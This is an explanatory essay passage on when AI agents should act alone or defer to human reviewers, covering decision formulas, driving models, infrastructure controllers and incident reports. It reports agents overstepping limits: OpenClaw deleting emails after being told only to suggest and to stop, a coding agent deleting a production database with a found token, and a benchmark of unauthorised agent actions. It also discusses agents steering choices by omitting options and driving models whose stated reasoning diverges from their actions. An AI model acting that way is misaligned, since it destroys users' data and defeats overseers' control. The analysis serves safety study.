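Suppose a right action gains B, a wrong one loses L, and the agent's choice is wrong with probability p. Asking a reviewer costs c in time and attention. A perfect reviewer approves every right choice and replaces every wrong one with the right action, so:

value of acting alone = (1 − p) × B − p × L

value of asking = B − c

Acting alone is better when (1 − p)B − pL > B − c. Subtracting B from both sides leaves −p(B + L) > −c, which gives:

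p < c/(B + L)

With B = 10 and c = 1, an agent that could lose 10 should act alone if its chance of error is below 1/20, or 5 percent. If it could lose 10,000, the limit is 1/10,010, or about 0.01 percent. A reviewer who can veto a wrong action but not supply the right one is worth less, so the limit rises to c/L, which is 10 percent in the first case and still 0.01 percent in the second.

Real reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer corrects only a share r of them, the agent should act alone rather than ask when:

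p < c/(r × (B + L))

A worse reviewer raises this limit, which seems to say that agents should have more freedom when their supervisors are careless. The formula only compares acting with asking, however, and often the agent can also do nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, acting alone beats it only when p < B/(B + L), and asking beats it only when p < (B − c)/((1 − r)(B + L)). The table uses Anthropic's two catch rates as examples of r, and assumes that the reviewer never rejects a right action:

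| Errors corrected | Loss of 10: act alone below | Loss of 10: do nothing above | Loss of 10,000: act alone below | Loss of 10,000: do nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | never | 0.010% | never |
| 89% | 5.6% | never | 0.011% | 0.82% |
| 13.6% | 37% | 52% | 0.073% | 0.10% |

The agent should ask when its chance of error is between the two limits. With the weak reviewer and a possible loss of 10,000, that range is very narrow, and an agent with a 1 percent chance of error should not do the job. In this model, asking can be the best choice only if r is greater than c/B, which is 10 percent here, however large the possible loss. Testers who had already seen 50 requests had an r below 10 percent.

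Doing nothing can also cause a loss. If a full disk would cost the shop D, the agent should act rather than wait whenever p < (B + D)/(B + L). With D = 40 and L = 10,000, the limit on p rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

The probability that an agent will make an error is usually harder to estimate than how much an action could destroy or whether anyone could undo it. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.01 percent, an engineer would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error, on tasks like the real ones. The agent's own estimate is a poor substitute for these trials because the agent tends to pick options it has overrated.

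Companies now divide decisions between systems and people roughly by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires a person to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some tasks. Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only the uncertain or high-impact actions.

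Asking less often should also keep reviewers more alert. But an agent should be careful about using their past answers to decide when to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Many people would also reserve some decisions for humans, such as decisions about the use of force, however low the system's error rate.

### Machines that only propose

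In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* uses the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can. A tool AI and an agent AI both calculate which action would do best on some measure. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries out the action.

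Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents. Having a person approve every step slows a system down, so companies have a reason to drop the approval, as Google did when it let its data-centre cooling system apply settings instead of only recommending them. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Claude Code's new default, its automatic mode, fits the economic part of this argument. Anthropic reports that business users of this mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, although the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

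A tool might also recommend that its owner run it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a case where the owner asks a tool for the best plan that uses the owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The owner can refuse, but must then accept a plan that scores worse.

Eric Drexler's "The Open Agency Model" (2023) accepts that people will want AI to carry out large tasks, and proposes dividing the work as an organisation would. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose. Other systems then each carry out part of the chosen plan, with a limited job and budget, and report back. In the disk case, the model that suggests deleting the logs couldn't access the server, and a separate program with no say in the plan would delete them. No system in this arrangement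 needs both a long-term goal and the power to pursue it. But the critics have to be independent of the proposers, so the two shouldn't be copies of the same model.

In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighting each theory's predictions by the theory's probability. The Scientist AI could also guard an ordinary agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

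Suppose the Scientist AI gives a 90 percent probability to the theory that the old logs have copies elsewhere, in which case deleting them has a 0.1 percent chance of doing harm. It gives a 10 percent probability to the theory that they are the only copies, in which case deleting them has a 50 percent chance of doing harm. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5 percent. A system that considered only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent.

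When the Scientist AI serves as a guard, it filters options, but the agent behind it still chooses. Someone also has to set the risk limit. If a mistake could cause a loss of 10,000, then by the calculations above, the limit would have to be so low that the Scientist AI would need to distinguish a 0.01 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk.

### Who writes the shortlist

All these designs face the objection that whoever writes the shortlist steers the choice. Suppose a disk is full and an engineer would rank five responses, from best to worst, as moving the logs, enlarging the disk, deleting the logs, doing nothing and restarting the service. An agent that favours deletion offers only the last three. The engineer understands all three, chooses freely and deletes the logs, but would have moved them if the agent had listed all five options.

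Adding an option can steer a choice, as can leaving one out. The purchasing agent described earlier switched from x to y when somebody added z to the list, although it never bought z. People who compare options in a similar way would be vulnerable to the same trick.

The objection is right about who has influence, but the engineer's choice still has value. If doing nothing is always an option, the agent can't get the engineer to accept anything the engineer considers worse than doing nothing. It could get approval for deletion, but not for the restart. This protection depends on the engineer judging each option correctly, and the agent could deliberately make the restart sound harmless. Gwern similarly worries that a system built only to answer questions might manipulate its users into asking easier ones.

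Using several proposers would make it harder to steer the person's choice by leaving options out. If each of five proposers independently leaves out the best option half the time, all five leave it out only about 3 percent of the time. Five copies of one model could easily leave it out together, which would keep the figure near 50 percent. It also helps if the person can change a proposal instead of only accepting or refusing it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one of the systems in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, can return control to the person so that they can change the details before anything runs.

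### The agent that was only supposed to suggest

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete in another inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway, and continued after she twice told it to stop. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, cites her account of running to her computer because she couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

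Accounts differ on how much she lost. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the case as an attempt to delete her emails, but a speaker at a technology conference the following week said the agent had deleted her entire inbox.

The likely cause is a routine step called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Yue's instruction was part of that record, along with the contents of a very large inbox, and it was probably lost or weakened in the summary, while the task of clearing out email remained. Yue had first tried the agent on a practice inbox, where it behaved well, but that inbox was too small to show the problem. Even a thousand successful trials on it would have been little evidence of the error rate on the real one.

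Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent afterwards saved her request as a permanent rule in a memory file, which compaction doesn't alter. But the rule is still only text, and a model can read a rule and break it. OpenClaw was able to delete her email the whole time, and only her written request restricted it to proposing deletions. If Yue had given it read-only access, it couldn't have deleted any email even after losing that request.

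## What happens when the selected option is a vehicle's path?

A driverless car may choose a new path ten times a second, which is too often for a person to approve each choice. At 45 mph, it travels 20 metres in that second. Software therefore has to select the path, and any check on the selection has to be nearly as fast.

### How a planner chooses a path

A conventional planner starts from what the sensors have detected and from predictions of where other road users will go. It generates candidate paths, each giving the car's position and speed over the next few seconds. It rejects those that would leave the road or come too close to someone, scores the rest for progress, comfort and risk, and selects the one with the best score. The car drives only the first moments of that path before the planner starts again with new sensor data.

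Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The planner scores each path by the metres it covers in six seconds, minus twice its discomfort on a ten-point scale, minus 50 for each percentage point of collision risk. With invented figures, it has this:

| Path | Distance | Discomfort | Collision risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the van now | 66 m | 2 | 0.5% | 37 |
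| Slow down, then pass | 30 m | 3 | 0.1% | 19 |
| Stop behind the van | 12 m | 1 | 0.02% | 9 |

A filter that rejects any risk above 0.2 percent removes the first path, so the car slows down. Without the filter, the car would pass at once, because progress outweighs risk in this score.

A tenth of a second later, the oncoming car may have turned off, and passing immediately may now be the best path. Replanning lets the car respond to such changes, but if the scores keep fluctuating, the car could edge out and back without ever passing the van. Designers can prevent this by adding a small bonus to the score of the path that continues the current one, which is a simple form of commitment.

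### Models that write reasoning and then a path

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a path. In Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, one network generates a sentence about what the car should do and why, and a second network then uses the first's internal state to generate a path for the next 6.4 seconds. AutoVLA, another open model, generates its reasoning as text, followed by tokens that represent small movements. Neither model has to list and score candidate paths.

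A model with several candidate paths may still have little to choose from. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) examined MindDrive, a model whose stated decision picks one of seven paths. In 86 percent of the video frames tested, all seven paths amounted to the same manoeuvre.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on KITScenes LongTail, a collection of unusual situations such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. A classifier picked out four steering and acceleration actions from each model's reasoning and compared them with the model's path. A model counted as fully coherent in a scenario only if all four matched.

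Alpamayo 2 was the best planner, with an average score of 5.06 on a scale where 10 means driving like an expert, 4 means a safe path that ignores the instruction, and 0 means a crash. Yet it was fully coherent in only 14 percent of scenarios, compared with 30 to 39 percent for three general-purpose models not specially trained to drive. Full coherence is a strict standard because all four stated actions must match the path. About 56 percent of Alpamayo 2's did, and if each matched independently at that rate, all four would match only about 10 percent of the time.

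The mismatch resembles the knowing-doing gap in text tasks, but here different parts of a model may produce the text and the action.

### Whether the text affects the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues took scenes in which a model's reasoning committed to going left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 66 of 74 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, which is close to chance.

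This test may be too harsh on Alpamayo, whose stated plans are often small moves within a lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. But relative to the lane, the car had moved left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Human annotators compared 100 of the model's sound statements with its paths and judged 74 consistent. They considered speed as well as direction, so their result isn't directly comparable with this test's, but bends in the road probably caused some of the 84 apparent contradictions.

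A model's stated reasoning and its path could agree because both follow from the same images, so agreement wouldn't prove that the reasoning determined the path. Manalu and colleagues therefore edited each model's reasoning and kept the images fixed. They measured how much further the path moved when an edit changed the reasoning's meaning than when it only paraphrased it. Rewriting the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an extra 0.64 metres on average and AutoVLA's by 0.26 metres. Blanking the cameras moved the paths by 3.28 and 2.58 metres, respectively.

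AutoVLA's paths usually matched its text but depended less on what the text meant. Deleting its reasoning had a larger effect (0.67 metres) than rewriting the decision. A weak response to false text can be appropriate, since a car whose cameras show a barrier on the right shouldn't turn right just because a researcher altered a sentence. But if the path would have been much the same with a different sentence, the sentence doesn't explain the path well.

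Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, replaced models' reasoning with rationales that called for incompatible behaviours. Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change, and neither did OpenREAD's as long as it had camera images. However, they used only one scene and call the result an "existence proof". Manalu and colleagues' edits did affect Alpamayo-1.5 across a much larger set of scenes, so the model's text must have some effect.

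Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models on questions about what causes what in a traffic scene. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the models' paths (r = −0.1). The model with the most accurate paths, for example, came seventh on the questions. However, 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Does incoherence make driving worse?

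Wagner and colleagues had each car follow the actions stated in its reasoning, using a simple model of vehicle motion to turn them into a path. This improved the scores of eight of the ten models, so their reasoning seems to have contained better plans than the ones they selected. Part of the gain may come from replacing badly formed paths with smooth ones, since the weakest planners gained most.

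Both Alpamayo models did worse when they followed their text. Alpamayo 2's score fell from 5.06 to 4.69. The conversion may also explain some of the drop, since a human expert's actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion. Still, Alpamayo 2's own path beat its stated actions in 62 percent of the disagreements that had a winner. MindDrive's text was also weaker than its path. When the two conflicted on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues found the stated decision wrong 71 percent of the time and the path wrong 13 percent.

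The best evidence about danger comes from Yu and colleagues, who first checked whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was worth following. Of 150 statements, 50 failed this check, mostly because they relied on something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Among the 100 sound statements, 7 of the 26 paths that were inconsistent with the reasoning were unsafe (27 percent), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent paths (3 percent). These percentages are uncertain because only nine paths were unsafe and one person labelled most of the data.

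Incoherence therefore seems to be dangerous when the reasoning is sound, and can be harmless or even helpful when the reasoning is flawed. Either way, it is a problem for oversight, because an inspector who reads that the car is slowing for a pedestrian can't tell from this whether the car will slow or whether there is a pedestrian.

### Making the path follow the decision

One remedy is to reward consistency during training. According to Yu and colleagues, NVIDIA's method for training Alpamayo includes such a reward, and other developers have adopted similar ones. Manalu and colleagues found mixed results when they compared a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained without reinforcement learning to Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with it. The later model's path responded more consistently to changes in meaning, but it followed its stated direction in 46 percent of scenes, compared with 49 percent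 for the earlier model. Reinforcement learning changes more than consistency, so this is only indirect evidence about the reward.

A run-time monitor can instead compare the text with the path while the car is driving. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the stated manoeuvre, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor flagged 21 of the 26 inconsistent paths and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent ones. It was less precise as a warning of danger, flagging 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. At that rate, a monitor checking ten plans a second would raise about two false alarms a second, although ordinary driving would probably trigger fewer than these deliberately varied scenes.

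Speed is another difficulty. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds, by which time the car would have made dozens of new plans. A model that only outputs probabilities took about a tenth of a second but flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. Requiring two alarms in a row made one version of the monitor much more precise but also made it miss more inconsistent paths. Yu and colleagues tested all of this on recorded data, so nobody yet knows whether acting on the alarms would make a car safer.

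Commit2Drive, from November 2026, builds the connection between decision and path into the planner. The model must output one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule can derive the same kind of decision from any path. Training includes examples of each permissible decision in the same scene, so the planner can't do well by ignoring the decision and copying what the expert did.

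On ten simulated routes, the system's stated decision contradicted its planned path in 1.8 percent of frames, compared with 83.5 percent for MindDrive. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision, the path followed it at least 99 percent of the time. Without the alternative examples in training, contradictions rose to 25 percent in a related test.

The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4 percent of frames. A car that plans to slow down over three seconds drives only the start of that plan before making a new one, which may maintain its speed. Commit2Drive binds each path to the current decision, which is weaker than the commitment Bratman had in mind because nothing holds the car to that decision afterwards. The binding also covers only speed. Driving improved modestly, with a success rate of 55.9 percent on the full benchmark, compared with 46.6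 percent for MindDrive when Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves and 55.1 percent in MindDrive's published results.

### Replacing an unsafe choice

Engineers can also leave the planner unchanged and put a filter after it. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple, thoroughly verified controller as a backup. A switch monitors the system and hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't keep safe. In a car, the fallback might be to brake in the lane. The switch needs a margin, as a decision deadline does, because braking that starts too late doesn't prevent the crash.

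Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed in 2017, supplies rules for when to step in. For a car following another vehicle, the minimum safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the car's response time. During the response time, the car might accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it starts braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

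Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the planner selects a path that closes the gap to 35 metres, the filter brakes instead. But if engineers assume that the vehicle in front can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared (B), the safe distance falls to about 32 metres and the filter allows the same path.

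A filter like this doesn't depend on why the planner chose a path, so incoherent reasoning doesn't weaken it. But it needs accurate information about where other road users are and how they may move. Its fallback must also be safe in the car's current location, which rules out stopping on a railway crossing. Overriding the planner can also reduce performance. When Zhang and colleagues used simple rules for red lights and imminent collisions to override Commit2Drive's decisions, its driving score on ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

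### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but was slow to act. The system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

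For most of those seconds, the failure was in evaluation. If a system predicts that an object will stay out of the car's lane, its planner has no reason to choose braking. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid a collision.

Hard braking could still have made the collision less severe, but the system was designed to rely on the human operator instead of braking once a crash had become unavoidable. As a rough illustration, a car at 43 mph covers about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared over that distance, it would slow to about 15 mph, whereas the Uber car hit the woman at 39 mph.

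Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing it. Uber therefore relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

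### School buses and other recent recalls

A recent recall shows a clearer error in ranking one action above another. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the driverless-taxi company Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. The software had determined that the car might be in the bus's way and "reasoned that it should proceed".

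Waymo traced its cars' driving past school buses, when they should have stayed still, to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as being in a bus's way, and its existing priority on not impeding buses then sent the car past the bus. Waymo changed the priorities so that staying still for a school bus outranked getting out of its way. The company reported 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

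The update may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The later incidents could have a different cause that new priorities wouldn't correct, such as a car failing to recognise the bus's signals. The NTSB is separately investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas.

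Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 are harder to assign to one step. In one, NHTSA reports that the cars might slow down on faster roads and then drive into standing water. They may have detected the water and wrongly judged it safe to cross, or judged it unsafe and driven on anyway. In the other, cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. NHTSA lists better detection of such zones as part of the planned fix. While Waymo worked on permanent fixes, it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and restricted freeway driving, which kept many of the dangerous paths out of the candidate set.

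## What happens when the system runs infrastructure or live computer systems?

Waymo reduced the risk from bad selections by limiting where its cars could drive. Google took a similar precaution when it let software control the cooling in its data centres. The software selects from a deliberately narrow range of settings, and operators can take back control at any time.

### Google's data-centre cooling

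At first, DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres only recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from sensor records to predict how efficiently a building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

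In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. Overhead, the energy the building uses beyond what its computers need, fell by 15 percent. If a building used 112 units of energy for every 100 its computers needed, cutting the other 12 by 15 percent would reduce its total use by 1.6 percent, to 110.2 units.

Operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a new version that applied its own settings. It repeats this cycle every five minutes:

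1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system drops actions that it has low confidence in or that break the operators' safety limits.
4. It selects the actions with the lowest predicted energy use and sends them to the data centre.
5. The data centre's own control system checks them against a second set of limits, then applies them.

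If the system breaks a safety limit, it automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn it off at any time, and the building's ordinary rules then take over without a sudden change in the equipment.

At launch, this version used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had before. Nine months later, the saving was about 30 percent. The 2016 figure of 40 percent measures something else, so comparing it with these savings doesn't show whether direct control saved more or less than recommendations did. Gamble and Gao say that Google gave up some possible savings by keeping the system to a narrow range.

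### How the system picks a setting

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar method at a university and a commercial building, and give the choice rule in detail. Each candidate consists of 12 values, such as a water temperature or whether a machine is on. At every step, the system samples 100,000 candidates that respect fixed limits on the equipment. Several networks predict the effects of each one, and the spread of their predictions, σ, measures how uncertain they are. For an upper limit on a sensor reading, a candidate passes the filter only if:

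predicted reading + α × σ ≤ limit

The system normally picks the remaining candidate with the lowest value of predicted energy + α × σ, where α sets how cautious it is.

Suppose α is 1, so the system adds the full spread to each prediction, and the water must stay below 10 degrees. A setting with a prediction of 9 degrees and a spread of 1.5 fails, because 10.5 is over the limit. Two other settings pass, one predicted to use 100 units of energy with a spread of 2, and the other 97 units with a spread of 6. The system picks the first, because its total is 102 and the second's is 103. This penalty gives some protection against the optimizer's curse, because the system is less likely to pick a setting with an uncertain prediction just because the estimate happens to be too low. Occasionally the system explores instead. It then subtracts the spread, which favours the second setting (91 against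 98), and uses softmax to pick at random from the settings that passed the filter.

The team alternated daily between this system and a conventional controller for three months at each site. The learned system used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

An early version of the model predicted energy use well, but its predictions often didn't depend on the actions. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks could make good predictions from the other sensor readings alone. Such a model is useless for selection because it predicts the same result for every candidate. Luo and colleagues tested for this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected.

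*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem with the fans and valves that cool a server floor at Google. A model that learned from three hours of small random changes ran the floor at 3 to 11 percent lower cost, depending on conditions, than one that learned from a week of ordinary records. The controller chose new settings every 30 seconds and could move each fan or valve only a limited amount per step, so it could correct a poor choice before much had changed.

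More recent evidence from working buildings is thin. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from a learned controller in a production data centre, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that deployment evidence has not kept up with the algorithms. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a "shadow mode" as one stage before a handover, in which an agent receives live data and chooses settings that the software logs but does not apply. Operators can see which settings the agent would have chosen but not what effect they would have had, because the later readings depend on the old controller's choices.

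### Choosing actions on a power grid

A transmission line that carries too much power may disconnect. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. To prevent this, grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the network to survive the loss of any one component, such as a line or a generator.

Suppose a city needs 120 megawatts and receives it over two identical lines that can carry 100 each. The operators have four candidate actions:

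| Action | Load on each line now | Highest load after losing one component |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 120 |
| Cut off customers who use 20 megawatts | 50 | 100 |
| Run a local power station at 30 megawatts | 45 | 90 |
| Connect a third identical line | 40 | 60 |

No line is overloaded now, but doing nothing breaks the rule because either line would have to carry 120 megawatts if the other failed. The other three actions satisfy the rule. The operators would probably connect the third line, since doing so burns no fuel and leaves nobody without power.

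*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that operators can relieve overloads by changing the connections inside substations, but that even a small test network allows a great many combinations. Twenty switches with two positions each, for example, give more than a million. On a real grid, operators also need a computer to simulate each candidate change with each component missing in turn, so testing 50 candidates against 1,000 possible losses takes 50,000 simulations.

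Learned controllers are designed to shorten this search. The one in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) intervenes only when the grid enters a hazardous state, and then selects from a small set of feasible actions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a policy learns on a small simulated network and then controls larger ones without further training. A separate safety module simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would load any line above 98 percent of its limit, the module blocks it and the controller takes no action.

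This check is weaker than the N−1 rule. In the city example, doing nothing leaves both lines at 60 percent, so doing nothing would pass the check. It is also a poor fallback when a line is already overloaded, because a grid can't pull over like a car.

Language models have begun to work on simulated grids too. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to diagnose faults and try repairs. After each action, a program calculates the resulting power flows, so the agent doesn't have to predict them itself. In one example, the agent disconnected a line, found that the voltage was now too high at two points, and lowered the generators' settings. An agent can safely learn from such a mistake in a simulator, but on a live grid it would need to simulate the disconnection before trying it.

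According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, learned controllers can do well on simulated benchmarks, but operators must also be able to check their recommendations. A benchmark score doesn't measure whether an operator with two minutes to decide could check them.

### Who makes safety decisions

Power grids and cooling plants run on operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The main official guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

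The guidance makes humans responsible for functional safety, meaning the prevention of physical harm. It advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can be unreliable and invent information. It places language models mainly in business systems, where they might work on data exported from the plant. It places other machine-learning models, such as those that predict faults, closer to the equipment.

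CISA and its partners advise operators to limit direct control by AI when no human is involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also advise setting thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. Google's cooling system had such a fallback in 2018. Manual control works only if the staff can still do it, and CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill.

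### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes without affecting customers, when it found that its credentials didn't match. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) points out that the agent could have stopped and asked a person. It could presumably also have looked for the cause of the mismatch without changing anything. Instead, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that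 hosted PocketOS's data.

To delete the volume, the agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found on the user's machine. According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the live database and its backups, so the command deleted both. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

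The deletion would have been reversible if it had been made through Railway's dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Railway's explanation that the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while a command sent by a program took effect at once. PocketOS therefore could not restore the volume on its own. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the customer got all its data back. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

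Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That may be true, but an agent that can read a user's files can use any passwords in them. Railway's system then accepted the agent's request as it would any other with a valid token.

When asked to explain itself, the agent listed its safety rules and said it had broken all of them. This is weak evidence of what it judged at the time, because a model can write a plausible account of a mistake afterwards. If it believed that the volume served only the staging environment, its evaluation was wrong, and its selection may have followed from that error. One rule it quoted forbade destructive "git" commands, which alter a project's saved code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover deleting a storage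 volume. With a token that could manage only domains, the agent couldn't have deleted the volume, whatever it believed.

### Acting beyond permission

PocketOS's agent was able to delete the volume, but nobody had authorised it to. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep in this way, using 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the user's permission.

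The test environment left those actions technically possible but always offered a permitted way to finish the task. The agent could also question a simulated user, who volunteered nothing. Each of four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. A language model judged the results. In a sample of 100 runs, it agreed with a human 97 times on whether the agent had overstepped.

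The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across combinations of model, effort and software. In one run, a user asked for the quarter's target figure, which the agent was supposed to find in its workspace. The agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That goes too far, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and most everyday tasks are probably less likely to lead to overstepping. However, they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

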